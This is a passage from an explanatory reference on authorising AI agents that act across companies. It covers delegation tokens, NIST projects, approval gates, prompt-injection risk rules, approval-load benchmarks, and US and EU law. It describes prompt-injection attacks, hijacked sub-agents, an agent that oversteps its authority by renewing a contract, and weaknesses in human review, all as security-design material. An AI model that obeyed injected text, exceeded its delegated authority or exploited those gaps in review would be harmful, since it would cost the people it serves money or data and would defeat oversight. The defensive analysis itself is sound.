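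Many operators do not even use existing protections. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined 7,973 live servers and found that over 40% offered their tools without authentication. It also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

### Testing delegation with a hijacked model

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker fully controls what an agent's model writes. They ask whether the rest of the system can still hold the agent to the authority it was given. They consider four threats:

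- An attacker manipulates an agent into misusing authority it legitimately holds, which makes it a confused deputy.
- A thief copies a token and uses it from somewhere else.
- Injected text leads an agent to acquire or use permissions its task does not need.
- An attacker takes over a sub-agent that has more authority than its part of the job requires.

Dantuluri and Sundi derive eight requirements from these and compare them with nine existing standards. Two of the standards, Macaroons and Biscuit, are capability tokens whose holders can add restrictions but not remove them. OpenID Connect is a sign-in standard built on OAuth.

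| Requirement | Standards that provide it directly |
|---|---|
| Every hop traces back to a person's grant | token exchange, Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Each hop can only narrow the scope | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| A token works only for the program it was issued to | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Credentials expire quickly | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Keys rotate automatically | SPIFFE |
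| Revocation promptly reaches every enforcement point | none |
| A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to its chain | none |
| Software outside the model makes the decision | OAuth 2.1, Macaroons, Biscuit |

No single standard covers the whole list, and Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard way to combine the existing standards for agents that delegate to other agents. The two rows marked "none" are especially difficult to handle between companies. If Ben loses his job at noon, the manufacturer has to tell the supplier quickly, and the supplier has to act on the message. A complete log would need entries from both companies.

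The paper also examines three toolkits for building agents and the MCP specification. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's authorisation rules. The three toolkits met none of the eight requirements by default. None of them claims to be an authorisation system, so this shows what developers have to add rather than a defect. It also agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's separate audit, which covered LangGraph too. MCP fully met only the requirement for short-lived credentials and partly met several others. (The paper's two tables disagree about whether MCP offers any key rotation, revocation or logging.)

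To fill the gaps, Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that issues a narrower token at each hop and checks every tool call. They compared it with another system they built, which gives every agent the same broad credential and lets the model decide what to do. All four threats succeeded against that system, and none succeeded against the broker. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 available actions with the broad credential, but an average of 1.5 with the broker. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, which is too short a delay to justify leaving it out.

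These results mostly confirm that the broker does what its designers intended. The 1.5 actions are exactly those in the sub-agent's task. The broker also rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens, as any system with sound digital signatures should. The tests used no live model, and the code is not public. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

The claim to have blocked the confused deputy holds only for calls outside the scope of an agent's token, which the broker stops. If an email tricks the purchasing agent into choosing the wrong delivery date for order 4471, the broker will allow the call because it is within scope. Dantuluri and Sundi's formal goal is only that a hijacked agent cannot exceed the authority delegated to it, and the tests support that.

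The tested design is also hard to split between two companies. Its broker signs tokens with a secret key, and anyone checking a token needs the same key. The manufacturer can either share the key, which lets the supplier create tokens in Ben's name, or keep it, which means the supplier has to ask the manufacturer's broker about every call. Public-key signatures avoid this problem because the supplier can check them without being able to produce them. The supplier would still have to trust the manufacturer to identify its staff and agents correctly.

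### The NIST project

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, proposed a project to apply existing standards to agents. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the NCCoE asks the public how to identify an agent, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need.

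The standards under consideration include MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management). SCIM automates creating, updating and removing accounts across systems. It could partly make up for the missing shared directory, for instance by removing Ben's account at the supplier when he leaves the manufacturer. It does not authenticate users or control what they may do.

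The first phase covers agents inside enterprises and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. That makes the project manageable but postpones much of what makes the supplier's decision hard. An enterprise can require its own agents to use a certain kind of credential, whereas a supplier has to deal with whatever its customers send.

According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo of NIST said the paper drew around 650 responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments. He also said the project would now cover consumer as well as enterprise uses.

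The NCCoE has since released a summary of the comments (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of September 2026 requires US federal agencies to use instead of "AI". That same month, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

In October, NIST published ten design tenets for agent identity systems, summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under the tenets, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The agent must not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The project is due to end with a practice guide that includes example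 systems from the NCCoE's laboratory.

### Extending old standards or writing new ones

NIST argues for building on existing standards. Shared passwords, long-lived tokens and overly broad access caused problems long before agents, and many organisations have yet to adopt the remedies. Companies that already use OAuth can also introduce delegation without replacing their sign-in systems. Galluzzo said that respondents were divided, but more favoured evolving the standards than starting again. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar views from a parallel NIST consultation on agent security, where commenters widely agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting.

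Those who want something new point to how agents differ from employees and ordinary software. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group that works on digital identity, planned to extend its existing list of identity risks to cover agents, but decided that agents needed a separate list. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, its reasons included that an agent may exist for only seconds, that anyone can copy it at scale, and that its abilities can change while its permissions stay the same. 1Password, which sells password and access management, argues that a fixed policy can go out of date when the program it governs can reason.

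A commenter from the firm Hushmesh raised a different objection under NIST's August post. When a supplier accepts an agent's identity, it also relies on the manufacturer's administrators, key storage and policy software, none of which it can see. If the agent calls a second company's agent, the supplier relies on that company's too. Hushmesh proposes a new architecture that would make these dependencies verifiable.

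The first two objections are good reasons for shorter permissions and more frequent checks, which existing standards can support. A different list of risks does not by itself justify a different kind of token. Hushmesh's objection is harder to meet by adjusting OAuth. Better cryptography could show the supplier which software the manufacturer runs, but not whether the manufacturer's administrators are careful about whom they add to the directory. Extending the current standards seems better for companies that already have a contract, and the most urgent gap is the lack of an agreed format for delegation chains. The argument for a new foundation is stronger for agents that meet without a prior agreement, a case that NIST's first phase leaves out.

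### What tokens cannot settle

A token can authorise the purchasing agent to send a message, but it does not control what the supplier does with the contents. Suppose the agent quotes a contract clause to explain the new delivery date. The clause's label lists Ben, Chen and Dana as its permitted readers, but the supplier's ordering system may show incoming messages to its whole sales department. The manufacturer could attach the label to the message, but the supplier's software would have to interpret and enforce it, and the manufacturer could not easily check that it did.

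Expiry and revocation do not delete the supplier's copy. A commenter from the software company Atsign claims that its product can revoke data already delivered. That could work for copies that the product still controls, but not for a price that Dana has written down. Combining data makes labelling harder still, and Booth and colleagues ask, without answering, how to judge the sensitivity of what an agent has gathered from several sources. For now the manufacturer has to rely on its contract with the supplier, and on data-protection law where a message contains personal data.

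Tokens also do not settle who is responsible for damage. Suppose the purchasing agent misreads Ben's request and moves the order to 10 May, and the production line stops for lack of parts. The token is genuine and the change is within its scope. The token proves that the manufacturer's agent asked for the change, but not that Ben wanted it. The manufacturer might blame the model provider, or argue that the parts supplier should have queried such a long delay.

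Existing law gives only partial guidance. At an identity conference in 2026, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that protection against fraudulent online purchases by AI agents currently comes from credit card regulations, as Biometric Update reports. Delegation law also exists, but it was written for human representatives, such as estate agents. A NIST workshop in May 2026 identified a need for stronger contract terms on vendors' responsibilities and incident notification, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The manufacturer and the supplier would be wise to agree in advance who pays for a mistake made with a valid token, and how long each must keep its half of the log.

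## When should a crossing need a second decision?

When the purchasing agent moved order 4471 to 10 May, its token was genuine and the change was within its scope. Someone who saw the change before it took effect might have asked Ben whether he meant March. But if the agent had to wait for a person before every action, Ben might as well do the work himself. The manufacturer must choose which crossings to hold at an approval gate, and the obvious ways of choosing select different crossings.

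### Six tests on the purchasing agent

The table applies six plausible tests to things the purchasing agent might do. "Yes" means the test requires a second decision. The manufacturer's databases keep old versions of their records, so someone can reverse an edit or a merge.

| Action | Hard to undo? | Reaches outsiders? | Data leaves its permitted readers? | Agent gains permissions? | Untrusted text shaped the request? | User's authority unclear? |
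|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Dana when the bolts will arrive | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Copy a delivery date from Dana's email into the production schedule | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Summarise the contract for Ana | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Email Dana the price list because Ben asked | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Take the administrator role to merge two records for Ben | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
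| Change a supplier's bank details because an email asks | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Requiring a second decision whenever any answer is "yes" would hold up all six actions, including the question about bolts. Counting the "yes" answers does not work either, because the change of bank details gets two, the same as the question about bolts, but could cost far more.

The change of bank details looks reversible because nothing is lost until the next payment goes out. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, defines an agent's maximum completed effect as the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision. The edit is better judged by that effect, which is a lost payment if the manufacturer's payment software pays whatever account is on file. A gate could go before the edit or before the payment, and OpenAI recommends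 placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit.

Reading is also hard to undo, though it doesn't change any data. If an agent reads sensitive customer records and drafts a reply, a person can stop the reply, but the agent might still disclose the records through another channel it is permitted to use.

The test of authority catches cases the others miss. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and amount may be permitted, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody authorized the agent to do. Similarly, the purchasing agent could agree to a longer contract with the supplier in return for faster delivery.

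Gaining a permission matters mainly because of what it lets the agent do later. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that any change to an agent's tools, credentials or network access deserves the same scrutiny as an irreversible action, because it affects every future task. Such changes can also happen without the agent requesting them. For example, an update may add a write function to a read-only connection to another system. OpenAI advises keeping the new function blocked until its owner has reviewed it.

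Software can apply some of these tests more easily than others. Labels show whether data is going to someone not permitted to read it and whether untrusted text was in the context. An enforcement point can detect an outside address or a request for a new role. People can sort tools in advance by how reversible their effects are. Often nobody has written down whether Ben has the authority to commit the company to something.

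### Rules about combinations

A purchasing agent reads supplier email all day, so a rule that blocked crossings whenever untrusted text was present would block almost all of them. Some security writers look for dangerous combinations instead.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The purchasing agent has all three, since it can open the price list, read Dana's email and reply to her. Willison advises people who connect tools themselves to avoid the combination. He distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because he considers that rate a failing grade in web security.

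Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. The form of the rule comes partly from the Chromium browser team. Willison's *Chromium Docs* (2025) quotes the team's 2019 guideline that code should combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

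The manufacturer could satisfy Meta's rule in several ways. Without A, the agent would read email only from trustworthy senders, which is awkward for an agent that deals with suppliers. Without B, it could write to Dana but not open the price list or reach any sensitive system. Without C, it could read both the quote and the price list, but a person would check each outgoing message. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session if the change breaks the path from hostile text to harm. The agent could correspond with Dana first, then permanently lose its ability to send email before opening the price list. It could still compare her quote with the list, but Ben would have to send the answer.

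In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) conceded that his trifecta covers only data theft and welcomed Meta's addition of "change state". But he objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as those in an isolated test environment. Meta then changed "safe" to "lower risk". The rule holds under Ayzenberg's reading, but someone still has to decide which systems are sensitive. The production schedule, for example, contains few secrets, but a wrong date in it can stop a factory.

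McKerchar raises a more practical difficulty. People want agents that read their data, understand outside information and act on it, and such agents have all three properties. The rule then requires supervision but doesn't specify which actions need it. If everything that changes state or leaves the company needs approval, Chen has to approve even the question about bolts.

The rule also counts properties within a single session, but McKerchar points out that a hostile instruction saved in the agent's memory carries over into every later session.

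Meta does not claim that the rule covers an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and warns that a user may confirm a prompt blindly. An agent that reads no untrusted text could still give the wrong delivery date. Combination rules seem most useful when a company is designing an agent, because they show where an attacker could do serious damage, and the company can apply them without estimating how well the model resists attack. They are too coarse for deciding which of the agent's hundred emails a person should read.

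### What a gate is worth

The following cost test is this reference's own illustration. A gate pays when

p × L × c > k,

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, L is the loss if it goes ahead, c is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, and k is the cost of a review, including the delay and any harmless work the reviewer wrongly refuses.

Suppose a review costs $5 and Chen catches 70% of harmful actions. (All the figures are invented.) If one in 500 payments to a new bank account is fraudulent and the average loss is $40,000, a review prevents an expected loss of

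1/500 × $40,000 × 0.7 = $56,

so the gate pays. It would pay even if only one payment in 5,000 were fraudulent. If one in 1,000 delivery questions goes wrong at a cost of $200, a review prevents a loss of 14 cents, and the agent should just send the email.

The six tests help estimate p and L. Untrusted text and unclear authority raise p. An irreversible effect, an outside recipient or a new permission raises L. Because the test multiplies p by L, an action can score badly on one of them and still not need a gate. For example, the question about bolts cannot be recalled, but sending it by mistake would do little harm. The lethal trifecta identifies cases where both p and L are high.

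The share c depends on how much else the reviewer has to check. Suppose the agent sends 100 delivery questions and makes four payments to new accounts each day. If Chen has to approve the questions too, she may pay less attention and her catch rate may fall from 70% to 50%. She would then prevent $10 of expected loss a day on the questions, but the expected loss on the payments would rise by $64 a day (4 × $80 × 0.2). The manufacturer would be worse off even if Chen's time were free.

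An attacker makes p harder to estimate. If payments need approval but changes to bank details do not, a thief will try to change the bank details. The test also works poorly for losses that would ruin the company, because nobody can tell from experience whether the chance of such a loss is one in ten thousand or one in a million. It is safer to make actions that could cause such losses impossible.

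### Fewer approvals with PRUDENTIA

If reviewers get worse as requests pile up, the number of requests an agent needs to make matters. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues count them in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (February 2026). They start from products such as GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that reads files freely but asks the user before most other actions. Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES, Microsoft's system for enforcing labels. With labels, the agent has to ask only when software cannot establish that a call complies with the policy.

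Kolluri and colleagues define two measures. Let τ be the sequence of tool calls that an agent makes on a task, and v(τ) the number of those calls that break the policy and would need approval. The approval load, which they call "human in the loop" (HITL) load, is the sum of v(τ) over the tasks that the agent completes. The task completion rate within k approvals, TCR@k, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v(τ) ≤ k. TCR@0 is thus the share it completes without any approvals, and TCR@∞ the share it completes if someone approves every call.

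For example, suppose an agent completes one task without asking for approval, completes another after two approvals, and fails a third after asking five times. Its approval load is 2, because requests in failed tasks do not count. TCR@0 and TCR@1 are both one in three, and TCR@2 is two in three. Kolluri and colleagues leave out failed tasks because a person would probably notice that the agent was getting nowhere and stop it. Leaving them out is reasonable for comparing agents, but somebody has to answer at least some of those requests, so the load understates how often people are interrupted.

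These measures also show a flaw in earlier comparisons. Studies of label enforcement usually compared a protected agent's TCR@0 with the results of an unprotected agent whose calls all went through, which amounts to TCR@∞. Some of the utility that FIDES appeared to lose came from tasks it could have finished with a person's approval.

PRUDENTIA keeps FIDES's enforcement but changes how the agent plans. It gives the main model each tool's policy and the current label of the model's context, so the model can predict which calls will need approval. Before the model opens a hidden variable, it must explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it will make afterwards. It can then ask the user to endorse the data, or open the variable without asking, which makes its context untrusted.

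Suppose Ben forwards an email that lists ten jobs, each of which requires a trusted context. If the agent reads the email without Ben's endorsement, it needs ten approvals, but if Ben endorses the email first, one decision covers all ten jobs. If the agent only has to summarise the email, asking Ben to endorse it would waste his time, because no consequential action follows.

Endorsement replaces ten reviews with one, which makes that review more important. Ben has to notice a bad item among the ten before the agent has proposed doing anything about it. In the cost test, the manufacturer incurs k once instead of ten times, but L becomes the loss from everything the email could cause. Endorsement therefore makes sense for a short email that Ben can read properly, but not for a 60-page attachment.

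PRUDENTIA has no matching option to declassify data all at once. Kolluri and colleagues considered one but decided that a person should approve each call, because whether private information should be released usually depends on the situation. For example, Chen may be happy for Dana to learn one price in connection with one order, but if Chen declassified the whole price list, the agent could later send any of it to anyone.

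On the AgentDojo benchmark, OpenAI's o3-mini produced these averages over five runs:

| Agent | Approval load | Completed with no approvals (TCR@0) | Completed with at most one (TCR@1) | Completed with no limit (TCR@∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% | 54.4% | 62.5% |
| Uses labels only | 32.4 | 35.5% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% | 60.8% | 64.3% |
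| PRUDENTIA | 16.4 | 59.1% | 66.1% | 69.8% |

Labels alone remove a third of the approvals without reducing the number of completed tasks. Most of the remaining reduction comes from hiding data, which FIDES already did, and a little comes from PRUDENTIA's planning.

PRUDENTIA's planning helps more with a stronger model. With GPT-5, its human-in-the-loop (HITL) load was 7.3, compared with 41.3 for FIDES and 52.0 for asking every time. With GPT-4o, an older model without step-by-step reasoning, PRUDENTIA's load was 23.8, compared with 7.8 for FIDES, and it completed fewer tasks on its own than FIDES, though more in total. The claim that its planning "consistently reduces HITL load compared to all baselines" holds for the three reasoning models in the results but not for GPT-4o.

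The extra planning is cheaper than a minute of Chen's time. With GPT-4o, a task cost about 4 to 6 US cents, compared with about 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the agent that used only labels.

On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use web browsers, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. This was easier to achieve because the only user tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, neither of which requires the agent to read untrusted text.

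No people took part in these experiments. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would approve the necessary calls in a harmless run and stop any call that came from an injected instruction, which means c = 1 in the cost test. The absence of successful attacks on AgentDojo therefore depends partly on this assumption, but the number of requests was measured. Fewer requests should help people decide well, because frequent security prompts led users to approve without thinking in research that Kolluri and colleagues cite. They leave the design of the approval screen to future work and warn that an attacker may try to manipulate what it shows.

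The counts also depend on the policy. Outgoing data had to meet only one of the two main policies, as in the earlier FIDES tests, so a manufacturer that required both would presumably see more requests.

PRUDENTIA would have allowed the change to 10 May without anyone's approval, because Ben made the request in a trusted context and all the labels were correct. Kolluri and colleagues say that labels can replace approval as a defence against attacks, but not as a check on a model that misreads its instructions. A company that adopts label enforcement still needs gates to catch serious mistakes.

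### Refuse, ask, delay or log

A second decision need not be a person clicking "approve". The available responses suit different crossings:

| Response | Suits | Example for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | actions with no legitimate use in the task, or a loss the company could not bear | giving itself a permanent administrator role |
| Ask one person | rare actions that are costly or hard to undo, and often legitimate | telling Dana one price |
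| Ask two people | large losses that one deceived or dishonest person could cause, or data with two owners | paying a large sum to a new account |
| Delay | actions that someone can cancel, and whose errors someone is likely to notice | changing a delivery date |
| Allow and log | frequent actions with small or reversible effects | asking when the bolts will arrive |

A system can refuse a crossing at any hour without a reviewer, but the refusal has to come from enforced policy. OpenAI distinguishes enforced controls from advisory checks, such as a second model that recommends escalation, and warns against relying on advisory checks alone for effects that must never happen automatically. If the system refuses too much, people who cannot get their work done may move to unsupervised tools. When a legitimate task comes to need more permissions than it has, OpenAI recommends pausing it and asking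 for a new decision.

The person who decides should have authority over whatever is crossing. Chen can release a price that belongs to the manufacturer but not a clause that the supplier has restricted. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. Asking only whether the agent may use the email tool is useless, because the agent uses it all day. McKerchar wants each approval tied cryptographically to one request, for instance with a fingerprint check on the reviewer's phone, so that the agent cannot fake or reuse it. He estimates the delay at seconds to minutes for an action and hours for a change to the agent's own permissions. The manufacturer also has to decide what happens when nobody answers, and the sensible default is to refuse any crossing that needs approval.

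A second reviewer is worth paying for only if they catch what the first one misses. If c₂ is the share of those missed actions that the second reviewer catches, and k₂ the cost of the second review, dual approval pays when

p × L × (1 − c) × c₂ > k₂.

For the payments above, a second reviewer who catches 70% of what Chen missed prevents an expected loss of $80 × 0.3 × 0.7 = $16.80, which is more than the $5 cost of the review. But two people who read the same misleading summary tend to make the same mistake. If the second reviewer catches only 20% of what Chen missed (c₂ = 20%), the benefit falls to $4.80, which is less than the review costs. The second reviewer should therefore check something different, for instance by calling the supplier on a number already on file. This reasoning doesn't apply to data with two owners, because each owner decides about their own restriction rather than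 checking the other's work.

Delaying an action takes less of a person's attention than asking them to approve it. The agent could tell Ben that in an hour it will move order 4471 to 10 May unless he objects, and he would probably see the mistake. A delay works only if the action can still be cancelled and somebody is looking. It does little for a leak, because Dana will not complain that she has received the price list by mistake.

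Logging doesn't prevent harm, so it suits actions whose harm the company can find and repair. OpenAI's minimum record covers who started the task, which agent acted, the action and its destination, any approval, and the effect. Logs can also help the company decide where to place its gates. McKerchar suggests first running a policy engine in a mode that records what it would have blocked but lets everything through. A month of these records would show how many requests Chen would get and how many were worth her time. Because this mode offers no protection, the company should still block the worst actions from the start.

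The list of actions exempt from approval needs as much care as the list of actions that require it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations. Anthropic had mistakenly exempted one common network command, which was enough to let secrets leave a developer's machine without an approval request.

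## What do laws and official guidance require at a crossing?

Governments have already made part of the approval decision for some crossings, so organisations can't base it on a cost test alone. For example, a defence contractor may not skip a review because it is more convenient to just email a secret drawing. Most of the binding rules date from before AI agents, so applying them to an agent takes some interpretation.

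### The NIST control catalogue

US federal agencies must use NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) to choose security measures for their systems. A private company needs to use it only if a contract or regulator requires it. The fifth revision came out in 2020 and has had smaller updates since. Each entry in the catalogue is called a "control", and many controls have numbered enhancements that an organisation can add.

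Many entries in NIST's control catalogue contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. AC-4, the control on information flow, requires an organisation to write and enforce its own policy on where information may travel within a system and between connected systems. NIST warns that a transfer between domains may break the policy of either one, and expects the information's owners to provide guidance at the enforcement points between them. Most of the enhancements to AC-4 concern guards and filters that are used between networks at different security levels and that ordinary commercial products generally lack.

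One enhancement, AC-4(1), uses labels to decide which flows to allow. In one of NIST's examples, a set of personal data carries a tag that forbids combining it with other types of data. The tag partly addresses the aggregation problem by expressing a rule that Denning's join cannot, but somebody still has to foresee which combinations are dangerous.

Under AC-4(9), the organisation specifies which information flows a person must review and when. NIST expects filters to handle every case that software can decide, and suggests human review where a fully automated decision is impossible. The agent's free-text emails to Dana seem to call for human review, since no filter can establish that a paragraph contains no secret. But nothing in AC-4(9) prevents a manufacturer from installing a second language model, calling it a filter and concluding that no person is needed.

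Under AC-3(2), dual authorisation, two authorised people must approve any command or action the organisation has listed. NIST presents this as a defence against insiders and suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to consider whether waiting for a second person could endanger the public in an emergency. It doesn't address the case where two honest reviewers approve a bad action because they read the same misleading summary, which is probably more likely than collusion with an agent's requests.

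AC-6, least privilege, needs little interpretation because it already covers "processes acting on behalf of users". Its enhancements include periodic reviews of users' privileges and a log of every use of a privileged function. AC-6(8) addresses something close to the confused deputy problem: it requires that listed software not run with higher privileges than the person using it. If the manufacturer listed the purchasing agent, the agent could not use an administrator role while working for Ben, who is not an administrator. Chen's temporary grant for merging supplier records would then break the rule, and an administrator would have to do the merge or start the agent herself.

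SC-7, boundary protection, requires an organisation to monitor and control communications at its external connections and at key internal points. Traffic may reach outside networks only through managed interfaces such as gateways and firewalls. The enhancements include blocking all traffic that isn't specifically allowed and regularly testing whether data can be smuggled out. Under SC-7(9), the organisation detects and stops outgoing traffic that threatens other people's systems. This is useful when an agent can run code, but it would not stop an email containing the price list, because that email doesn't threaten anyone's system.

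The catalogue also has a control, AC-3(9), that addresses what the other company does with the data, which tokens do not restrict. Information may leave only if the receiving system provides specified protections and the sender has checked that the content is suitable for release. When software cannot verify the protections, NIST accepts inspections or a written agreement as evidence.

A companion publication, SP 800-53B, sets minimum controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact. SC-7 is required at all three levels, and AC-4 and AC-6 are required at moderate and high. Dual authorisation, controlled release and human review of information flows are not required at any level. Even for a federal system whose failure would be catastrophic, the minimum controls therefore do not require a person to approve a crossing unless the agency adds that requirement.

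### Overlays for AI agents

An overlay is a set of controls selected from the catalogue for one kind of system, with some of the blanks filled in and guidance added. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced a series of overlays for AI in August 2025, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. These could settle questions such as whether a model's verdict counts as an automated flow decision.

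NIST has not published either agent overlay, and both were still listed as proposed use cases in December 2026. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the series has so far produced an annotated outline for predictive AI, released as a discussion draft in January 2026. NIST renamed the project in October to comply with the "super intelligence" order. That order leaves existing regulations and contracts unchanged, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence*. NIST's separate project on agent identity is also at an early stage, and the concept paper by Booth and colleagues is a draft that creates no duties.

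For now, an agency that deploys an AI agent has to apply the general catalogue and decide for itself what the catalogue leaves unspecified, so two agencies could follow the same control and put their approval gates in quite different places.

### Who may classify and downgrade

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets out the main US rules on classified information. These rules bind federal agencies and, through contracts, the companies that work for them. The order distinguishes two kinds of classification.

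Original classification is the first decision that something needs protection. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates, and government officials with a written delegation may make it. Nobody at a private contractor can hold this authority. Those who hold it must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause, and they need training every year.

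People perform derivative classification when they summarise or quote material that is already classified. They do not need original classification authority, but they must respect the earlier decisions and carry the markings forward to the new document. Each person must also be identifiable by name and position or by a personal identifier.

Suppose the manufacturer makes parts for the US military, and a cleared employee asks an agent to combine two secret drawings into one specification. The agent can work out the markings by Denning's rule, but the order places the duty to mark on "persons", who must take training every two years. On a plain reading, the employee has to adopt the agent's proposed markings as her own. The order also limits access to people who have been officially found eligible, have signed a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know. An agent cannot sign an agreement,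 so it can handle the drawings only as part of a system that an agency has approved and that cleared people use.

Downgrading, which moves information to a lower level, is more restricted than marking. The official who classified the information may downgrade it, as may that official's successor or supervisor, provided they hold original classification authority. The originating agency can also delegate declassification authority in writing. Neither permission to read a document nor administrator access to the computer that stores it gives someone the right to downgrade it.

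An agent could still search old files for passages that a classification guide no longer protects, propose redactions, and assemble the case for an official to decide. It could also apply a decision that an official has already made. An original classifier normally sets a date or event for declassification, so removing the restriction on that date requires no new judgment. Documents also carry a marking on each portion, so an agent could copy out only the portions marked unclassified.

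But even that extract may need human review. Under the order, officials can classify a compilation of unclassified items if together the items reveal an association that meets the usual standards for classification and that no single item reveals. Software can flag a suspicious collection, but only an official with the right authority can decide to classify it.

Releasing information by mistake also does not change its classification. If the agent emails a secret drawing to the wrong address, the drawing is still secret, and everyone with a copy still has to protect it.

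### Personal data under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to organisations established in the EU, and to some outside it that serve or monitor people there. The GDPR covers only information about identifiable people, so it covers Dana's emails but not the price list.

Suppose the manufacturer is in Germany, and Ben asks the agent to have a replacement part sent to Ana's home. The agent emails Ana's name and address to the supplier. The manufacturer is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. If an outside company runs the agent on the manufacturer's behalf, that company is a processor. The agent is neither, because both roles belong to people, companies and public bodies, so the manufacturer cannot blame the agent for an unlawful disclosure.

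Under Article 28, a processor needs a contract and may use the data only on the controller's documented instructions. A log of Ben's request may well count as documentation. An injected instruction in Dana's email is not an instruction from the controller, since Dana has no authority to instruct the processor. If a processor decides for itself why and how to use the data, the law treats it as a controller for that use. The article's wording doesn't make clear whether this also applies when an agent overreaches and no human at the processor decided anything.

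The rules on further processors are harder to reconcile with how agents work. A processor may bring in another only with the controller's written authorisation. The authorisation can be general, but the processor must then tell the controller about each change and give it a chance to object. If the agent finds a translation service halfway through a task and sends it Ana's delivery instructions, the controller has had no chance to object, and there is probably no suitable contract with the service. The practical remedy is to keep a list of approved recipients and enforce it outside the model.

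The supplier is often a controller in its own right, because it decides how to run its deliveries and keep its customer records. Article 28 does not then govern the manufacturer's disclosure to it, but the manufacturer still needs a legal basis and may send only what the purpose requires. The delivery requires Ana's address but not her job title or the rest of the email thread, so an agent that forwards the whole thread for context would break the rule even though Ben asked for the delivery.

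Sending personal data outside the European Economic Area brings in Articles 44 to 49. The usual options are:

- The European Commission has decided that the destination protects data adequately.
- The exporter has put safeguards in place, such as the Commission's standard contract clauses.
- A narrow exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

The EU's highest court held in the 2020 *Schrems II* case that signing standard clauses is not always enough. Before the transfer, the exporter must check whether the destination's law lets the recipient honour the clauses, and an agent cannot do this by reading the recipient's privacy page. The crossing may also happen earlier than the manufacturer expects. If a provider outside the area hosts the model, putting Ana's address into the context window sends it abroad before the agent has called any tool.

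These rules require advance decisions about recipients, purposes and countries, which an enforcement point can then apply. None of the rules requires a person to approve each email.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A self-employed driver might have a claim under this article if the agent rejects their bid for the manufacturer's regular delivery work. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the driver can still demand that a person review the decision, so a person may become involved only after the crossing. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that companies could use the contract exception even where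 a person could have made the decision.

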